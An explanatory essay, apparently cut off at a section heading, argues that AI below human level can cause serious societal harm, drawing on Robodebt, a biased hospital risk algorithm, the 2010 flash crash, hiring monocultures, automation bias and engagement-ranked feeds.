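# Whether AI Must Reach Human-Level Intelligence to Cause Serious Societal Harm

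## What does it mean to say that AI need not be human-level to do serious harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that perform tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or playing chess. The best-known warnings about AI concern machines at least as intelligent as people. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted that such machines would build still more intelligent ones in an "intelligence explosion", and the physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes both fears and rejects them.

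A rival claim is that AI systems below human level can do serious harm, mainly by making existing social problems larger, faster or harder to correct. What this claim means depends on the definitions of "human-level" and "serious harm", and writers on all sides use both phrases loosely.

### Narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of similar tasks. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only choose chess moves. Human-level AI, which most people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data or programming. Superintelligence would exceed the best people at nearly all of those tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI and AGI similarly, and uses the term general-purpose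 AI for systems that handle a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose AI because they handle too many kinds of task to be narrow, but that breadth alone does not make them human-level.

People disagree about where human level begins. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. The company's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected that what counts as valuable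 work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, and smarter at what. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports both objections and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

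*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten components, each worth 10%, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Because each component is capped at 10%, a later model would gain no points over GPT-5 for settling a famous mathematical conjecture, and a model with full marks in nine components and zero in the tenth would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A system that could do most paid office work but could not store long-term memories would therefore fall short of their definition, though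 it might meet OpenAI's.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine reasoning, emphasizes learning over performance. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Even careful definitions leave gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, points out that the educated-adult standard leaves open whether performing only when prompted is enough.

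### An uneven set of abilities

The definitions matter more because machines have improved unevenly, so different tests can give different answers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It also reports that the proof was verified by the volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Yet on a test released the same month, the best models struggle with tasks involving coffee mugs.

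That test comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 elementary questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly in each of four attempts, sixteen correct answers in all. GPT-6 Astra, which had helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between primes, answered correctly on 96.8% of single attempts but scored 83.4% on the strict measure. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Visual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up about three-quarters of all wrong answers.

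The selection of questions favours people, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four human raters had solved. The figures therefore don't show that people pass and machines fail. Individual raters still got only 90.8% right, which is below GPT-6 Astra's rate on single attempts, and they didn't have to answer each question sixteen times. The more robust finding is that people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of task. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always solve. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest subjects for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of task, human accuracy tended to be lower where machine accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

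Other tests show wider gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 85 picture puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Coding agents allowed to write their own image-analysis programs scored only between 24.7% and 50.6%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the numbers may be out of date. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

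AI ability is also uneven within single subjects. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and computer science, the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models beat all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they did, Gowers reasoned, they would have produced far more results, given their speed.

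Any list of what AI cannot do also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. That judgement no longer held by the end of the year. A model's measured "level" also depends partly on the software built around it. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% when the software let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

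All this fits an older view of intelligence, as a space of many dimensions, better than it fits a single scale. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* follows the philosopher Aaron Sloman in taking this view, and holds that AI systems occupy places in that space unlike those of any animal. On this view, "below human level" means only that a system falls short on many cognitive tasks. The system could still surpass every living person on others, possibly including a dangerous one.

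### Three grades of harm, and what a counterexample can prove

Harm needs to be graded, as ability does. Serious harm here means harm to many people or to an institution such as a court system or the press. Catastrophic harm is mass death or lasting damage to whole societies, and existential harm is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The *Communications of the ACM* viewpoint grants that a medical program that recommends the wrong treatment, or a self-driving car that crashes, threatens individual people, but it denies that such machines threaten humanity, so a list of chatbot scandals does not contradict it.

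If AI must reach human level to cause a given grade of harm, then no system below that level could cause it, so one sound counterexample refutes the claim. That counterexample also refutes the claim for lesser grades of harm, since anything that causes mass death has also harmed many people. It doesn't refute the claim for greater grades. Even a thousand proven cases of serious harm from weak systems would leave open whether causing extinction requires a strong one.

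In a sound counterexample, the harm must be as serious as the claim requires, the AI must have made a difference to it, and the system must have been below human level. The last condition is open to dispute in recent cases, since anyone who accepts Brockman's view of GPT-6 Astra can deny that harm from that model came from sub-human AI. Older, simpler systems provide clearer evidence because nobody thinks a program that ranks videos is a general intelligence.

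For the upper grades of harm, the counterexamples are scenarios, and a scenario can be a valid counterexample yet show little about AI. The viewpoint's own exception is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 American plan to destroy Soviet missiles with lasers from space. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have intervened. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop the response. A crude program with authority over such weapons could start a nuclear war, which refutes the claim that catastrophe requires human-level AI. But a faulty switch wired to a warhead would refute it equally well. The harder question is which routes to catastrophe are likely, and how much each depends on the AI's ability.

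### Two claims and three positions

"AI need not be human-level to be dangerous" can mean either that general ability is unnecessary or that low ability is enough. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a distinction by Morris and colleagues between depth, which is how well a system performs particular tasks, and breadth, which is how many kinds of task it covers. Human-level AI needs both. A biological design program that outperformed every specialist would be deep and narrow, so harm from it would support the first claim but would not count against the view that danger requires great skill. A chatbot that gives millions of people plausible but unreliable advice is broad and shallow, so harm from it supports the second claim. The missile-warning system that reacted to geese was neither broad nor deep.

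Treating the claims as one makes the case look stronger than it is, because evidence for one gets counted as evidence for the other. The causes of harm also differ. The design program becomes more dangerous as it becomes more skilled, whereas the unreliable chatbot and the medical program outside its specialty cause harm because of what they cannot do, and better systems might have done less harm.

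The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus gave the low-ability claim its best-known form in 2023. His *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* set aside the risk of uncontrollable superintelligent machines and focused on the near-term risk from "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems with huge numbers of users and growing access to other software. In this account, the danger depends more on a system's power than on its intelligence, and its power often depends on what it can access. Marcus warned that if AI-assisted terrorism or propaganda led to nuclear war or a deliberate epidemic, a great many people could die, even if humanity was not "wiped from the earth". He presented this catastrophic but not existential harm as a possibility whose likelihood nobody knows. The argument does not assume that AI has stopped improving. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus,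 2026) called the proof "genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the work for months.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* focuses on AI systems that have a single dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, but may be mediocre at everything else. It argues that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks should come from such systems rather than from AGI. It also concedes that some dangers, including loss of control, do depend on AGI.

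Other writers treat that concession as the main point and hold that the gravest risks begin only near or above human level. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the Riemann proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons take 90%. The uranium is not immediately deadly, but the worry is that the same process will continue until it threatens extinction, since methods that make AI good at anything testable could also make it good at improving AI. This position is compatible with everything Marcus and Transformer say about lesser harms. The disagreement is over catastrophic harm, and over whether weaker systems can also cause existential harm, only more slowly.

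### What would have happened without the AI?

Most of the harms in dispute, including email fraud and propaganda, are older than language models. Marcus quotes a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that these models let criminals produce phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) faster, more convincingly and in greater numbers. Even if that is right and AI now writes most phishing messages, the harm due to AI is only the losses that would not have occurred without it, and counting AI-written messages does not measure those losses.

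Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They use "uplift study" for an experiment that measures such an addition directly. Some people attempt a task with an AI model, others attempt it with a baseline such as ordinary internet access, and the researchers compare the results.

The amount of harm attributed to AI can depend on the baseline. Each new model may add very little harm compared with last year's, while the whole series adds a great deal compared with a world that had none of them. The first comparison helps decide whether to release another model, but judging whether AI causes serious harm requires the second. Both must account for substitutes, since a criminal without a chatbot might have hired a person or bought a template. Such comparisons work best for small, separable tasks,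 where researchers can give a chatbot to half of a group of volunteers and withhold it from the rest. When a technology reaches most of a society within a few years, no matching society without it exists, so researchers have to estimate the difference from weaker comparisons between places, periods or groups of users.

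## How can a system less capable than a person do harm on a large scale?

A computer system that replaces officials can make fewer errors than they did and still do more harm, if people catch fewer of its errors. Suppose that 200 clerks decide a million benefit claims a year. They get 2% wrong, or 20,000 cases, but supervisors, colleagues and appeals catch 80% of these errors, so 4,000 wrong decisions stand. A computer system then replaces the clerks. It gets only 1% wrong, or 10,000 cases, but people catch just 20% of these errors, so 8,000 wrong decisions stand, twice as many as before.

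The number of lasting errors is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that somebody catches and reverses. A system with a 1% error rate matches the clerks' rate of lasting errors only if people catch 60% of its errors. If people still catch 20%, the system's error rate has to fall to 0.5%. If the government reviews three million cases instead of one million because each decision is cheap, the 8,000 lasting errors become 24,000.

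These numbers are invented, and automation doesn't have to lower c. Software can keep complete records, and one repair can fix every case of the same kind, whereas 200 clerks would each need retraining. But the example shows why accuracy per decision is not enough to determine which arrangement does less harm. Automation can raise N by making each decision less expensive, and it can raise e unnoticed if it relies on the wrong measure. Speed and people's deference to the system both lower c. The formula also leaves out whether the errors affect different people or the same people every time.

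### Robodebt: many errors and weak correction

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, describes an automated process that compared tax office and welfare department records of each person's income and raised debts from the discrepancies. The search for overpayments went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

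Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year. The scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then go back to studying. For the other 13 fortnights the student earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns the student A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

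The division is correct, but it wrongly assumes steady earnings. Austaxpolicy points out that this assumption was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, and least likely for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, warned about the problem in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time: "they can't possibly have done that".

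The department could have kept false debts from lasting by checking each case before demanding money. Instead, as a lawyer told LSJ, the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the welfare agency to the recipient. Someone who received a demand in 2017 might need payslips from six years earlier to disprove it. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme called its use of averaging "essentially unfair". It also criticised putting the onus on recipients as unreasonable. In the formula's terms, the government raised N and left most of the work behind c to people who were often poor and had no access to the department's reasoning.

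According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. During the case, it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax-office income.

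Robodebt faced heavy public criticism for its errors by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging. Such a ruling could cancel one person's debt while the same rule went on producing others. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

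Redress has taken longer than the scheme itself lasted. A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations in 2023. After an appeal, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments that need individual assessment should start in mid-2028. About 125,000 people should benefit from a tax exemption for these payments, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the money it had unlawfully claimed.

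### Was Robodebt a failure of AI or of government?

An obvious objection is that Robodebt had little to do with AI. Its central calculation was a division that any clerk could do on paper, with no learning or prediction involved. The people who examined the scheme most closely blamed the government. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that it was "a costly failure of public administration". The judge who approved the first settlement also called it a "massive failure", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says that the evidence showed very little welfare fraud, contrary to the impression ministers had given for years, and that public service culture "is set from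 the top down".

Most of this objection is right. Ministers and officials chose the rule, decided who had to disprove a debt, and continued after the warnings. They all had human-level intelligence, so a lack of intelligence did not keep the scheme going. A much more capable system told to average incomes could have sent the same letters. One told to check the scheme against social security law might have raised the alarm, but the tribunal did that too, and the government carried on.

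Still, the objection doesn't show that serious harm requires human-level AI. The software did part of a caseworker's job, so it counts as AI under a loose definition, but the argument doesn't depend on the label. If a program that could only match, divide and subtract helped harm 433,000 people, then a machine needs very little ability to contribute to such harm when an institution acts on its output without checking it. The case supports the low-ability claim for serious harm, but it isn't evidence that machine learning makes such failures more common, and it has no bearing on mass death or extinction.

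It is also unclear how much of Robodebt's harm came from automation. The same welfare system produced another, larger set of unlawful debts through a separate method of calculating income. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) puts them at A$4.31 billion and almost three million people. If officials made many of those errors by hand, a bad rule can affect millions of people with little automation, and Robodebt's totals overstate what automation added. Checking every discrepancy by hand takes staff, which limits how many doubtful debts a department can pursue. Robodebt largely removed that limit, which is the best argument that automation did add to the harm.

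Australia has a current dispute of the same type as Robodebt over its targeted compliance framework, which penalises welfare recipients who don't meet the conditions of their payments. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on October 20 that some of the most severe automated penalties would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The responsible department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates say the government has not shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

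The suspension was a stronger correction than Robodebt received in its early years, though it came after the penalties had taken effect. A month later, the Australian tax office faced accusations of "another Robodebt" over letters about unpaid retirement contributions. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*, reports that the treasurer confirmed a pause in the letters while the tax office defended its results. That case is too unsettled to count as evidence of harm. Both it and the compliance framework involve ordinary administrative software, so neither shows what happens when an agency hands such decisions to a modern AI model.

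### When a system predicts the wrong thing

Errors are harder to catch when the system passes its accuracy tests. This can happen when developers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Social media companies, for example, use engagement as a proxy for what users value. Another well-documented case is a commercial program that American hospitals used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this program. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

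The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so by that test it was unbiased. But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, by about $1,800 per year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Because the program predicted cost accurately, it underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'.

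The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The program automatically selected anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

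That rise is the study's best-known result, but it comes from a simulation that uses patients' actual illnesses, which are never fully known when a forecast is made. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a practical repair could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the share without any improvement in the technique.

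This is a sound example of serious harm from a narrow system, though the study compared a program that had a bad target only with programs that had better ones. It had no data on how doctors would have chosen patients without a program. Doctors might have done no better, since the lower spending on Black patients began with human decisions and social conditions. The program carried that existing inequality into a new decision, through a score that looked like a neutral measure of medical risk. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast would still have ranked patients by cost.

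### Machines that act before anyone can stop them

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the proxy problem and how it gets worse when people cannot interrupt a machine in time. He imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener argued that in such cases people had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

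Wiener explicitly said that this danger doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Machines no more intelligent than people can still outperform them at particular tasks, because they are faster and more precise over a limited range. His example in 1960 was a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, though it remained clumsy in the endgame. People might understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, and an off switch is not enough for control unless someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a person's muscles work but the person can't sense the body's position and falls over.

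Fifty years later, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 came close to Wiener's description. The main official account is a September 2010 joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already volatile, a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

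The rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts only briefly, and they soon began reselling the contracts to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though real demand had not grown. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly traded at a cent or less, and others at $100,000.

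The futures market stopped falling when an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds. That was long enough for selling pressure to ease and buyers to return, and by about three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

Observers still dispute the causes. The British trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders he did not intend to complete, and prosecutors said this contributed to the crash. Under either account, simple programs reacted to each other faster than any person could diagnose the problem. The lasting damage was small because the market had a brake that also worked at machine speed and because exchanges could undo trades afterwards. Speed is most dangerous where a system's actions can't be stopped that quickly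 or undone later. Wiener's example was a machine that learns from war games how to control weapons and wins "on points" at the cost of national survival.

### One mistake in many places

The opening example left out the fact that 200 clerks make different errors, so an applicant misjudged by one may get a fair decision from another. If every office uses the same software, the applicant will get the same wrong decision at each one. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy.

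A shared algorithm can leave its users worse off even in normal times, although the crop analogy suggests a risk only in a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm to hire takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both kept their human evaluators.

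Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings become less likely the further they depart from the true order. Each firm's human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the two people they hire have an average combined value of 2.472. If both use their own evaluators, the average is 2.483, even though each evaluator is less accurate. When the algorithm wrongly ranks a poor candidate highly, the second firm to hire relies on the same mistaken ranking, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently. Yet neither firm would gain by being the only one to switch back to its own evaluator.

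The loss in this case is under half a percent, and a somewhat better algorithm would remove it. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when every firm pursues its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total. They call this reassuring, but a loss of up to half would still be significant.

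The guarantee also requires, roughly, that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. A biased proxy might violate the condition for some pairs, for instance by regularly ranking a sicker patient below a healthier one whose care costs more.

Both models measure the value of hires to employers. There is now also direct evidence about people whom every employer rejects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications. A person was unlikely to look at those again, because each position attracted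 an average of 2,404 applications.

Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions were independent and made at the average rejection rate, only about one person in 6,000 would get that result, although this is a rough guide because some positions are more selective than others. Identical models explain little of the difference, because few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, even though employers shared 42 models. The more common cause was that models were partly similar. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits repeatedly produced the same recommendation.

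Some applicants are weaker than others, so even independent human recruiters would agree about them to some extent. To test whether the pattern is special to algorithms, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere as often as they would be if employers decided independently. But the applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little to agree on. The comparison therefore probably overstates how independent ordinary hiring is, and some of the excess in the pymetrics data may reflect real differences between applicants.

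The company's models did not exclude anyone completely, either. When Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful of the 939 applicants with usable results got recommendations from 52 models. The harm is better described as people having to apply for more jobs to find work. In a simulation where people applied to a wider but still plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

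In the same data, the overall average concealed disparities in individual jobs. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators start to suspect discrimination when this ratio falls below 0.8. It was below that threshold by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of the jobs, and those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

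Using different suppliers may reduce shared mistakes less than expected with language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

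Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%, but that comparison exaggerates the problem, because all the simulated firms were filling the same job and should agree to some degree. The finding about accuracy matters more for the wider question, because it suggests that as models improve they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may become more alike. Progress towards human level therefore won't necessarily solve this problem.

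### Why human review catches less than expected

The usual safeguard against all these failures is to have a person check the output, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion, or assume that all is well when it raises no alert, instead of using their own judgement. This is called "automation bias". In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but failed to flag a few events. Students with the aid noticed 59% of those events, while students without it noticed 97%. Some also followed wrong instructions from the aid even though their instruments showed that it was mistaken.

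More recent experiments have found the same effect in professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, so the gaps don't show how much harm the wrong ones did. Even so, the inexperienced radiologists caught about as small a share of errors as the reviewers in the clerk example.

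Training people to use AI does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI diagnosis. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, and for half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, while real patients provide more clues and more time to reconsider. The doctors deferred to the chatbot even without the loss of skill that long reliance on AI might cause.

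Obermeyer and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. Doctors at the hospital made the final decision on most places in the care programme, and they saw patients' records alongside the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those of them whom a program trained to predict illness rated as sickest would have given 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Deference may not fully explain this, since enrolment also depended on administrative rules and other factors that the researchers could not observe.

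People sometimes trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. People seem to lose trust in a system when they see its mistakes, so the risk of deference is greatest with systems that are usually right or whose errors are hard to see. The presence of a human reviewer is therefore a poor guide to how many errors will be caught. An agency can measure this by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many its staff reverse.

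## Do recommendation algorithms and chatbots make existing social problems worse?

To judge whether a social media feed or a chatbot does harm, researchers have to ask whether people end up worse off with it than without it. They can't test it with planted errors, as an agency can test its reviewers, because nobody knows what a correct feed or conversation looks like in the way an agency knows what a correct benefit decision looks like. Political hostility, ethnic hatred and suicidal despair are also much older than either technology. Finding hatred on Facebook doesn't show that the platform made it worse, since people may have already felt it before they joined.

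### How a feed can favour hostile posts

A recommendation algorithm selects and orders what each user sees. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the likes, replies, shares and viewing time a post will probably attract. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that Twitter, now X, used in April 2023. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimated how likely the user was to take each of ten actions, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. The system combined these estimates into a score and placed higher-scoring posts nearer the top.

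The ranking code that Twitter published in spring 2023 scored posts partly by multiplying the probability that a user would like or reply to a post by a weight, which was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post about a tax proposal and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Those actions add 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12, to the post's score. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking a post that insults the other party's voters and a 3% chance of replying, those actions add about 0.43. The insult ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and any reply may be an angry objection.

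These probabilities are invented, but they show why the system only has to learn which posts people respond to and doesn't need to understand politics. The responses then become training data, and people who want an audience can see which posts get responses. Twitter's formula did heavily penalize posts that a user was likely to report or hide. That penalty restrains material people openly reject, but it does less to limit insults that people argue with instead of reporting.

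Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's algorithm on 806 American users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers normally vary, so a shift of 0.1 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, so engagement was a poor measure of what they wanted to see.

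The evidence is less settled on whether hostility itself attracts engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one field experiment, in which toxic posts or attacks on opponents drew more responses. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts got more than other posts. On that evidence, a feed might become more hostile just because it contains more politics.

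### What happens when researchers change the feed
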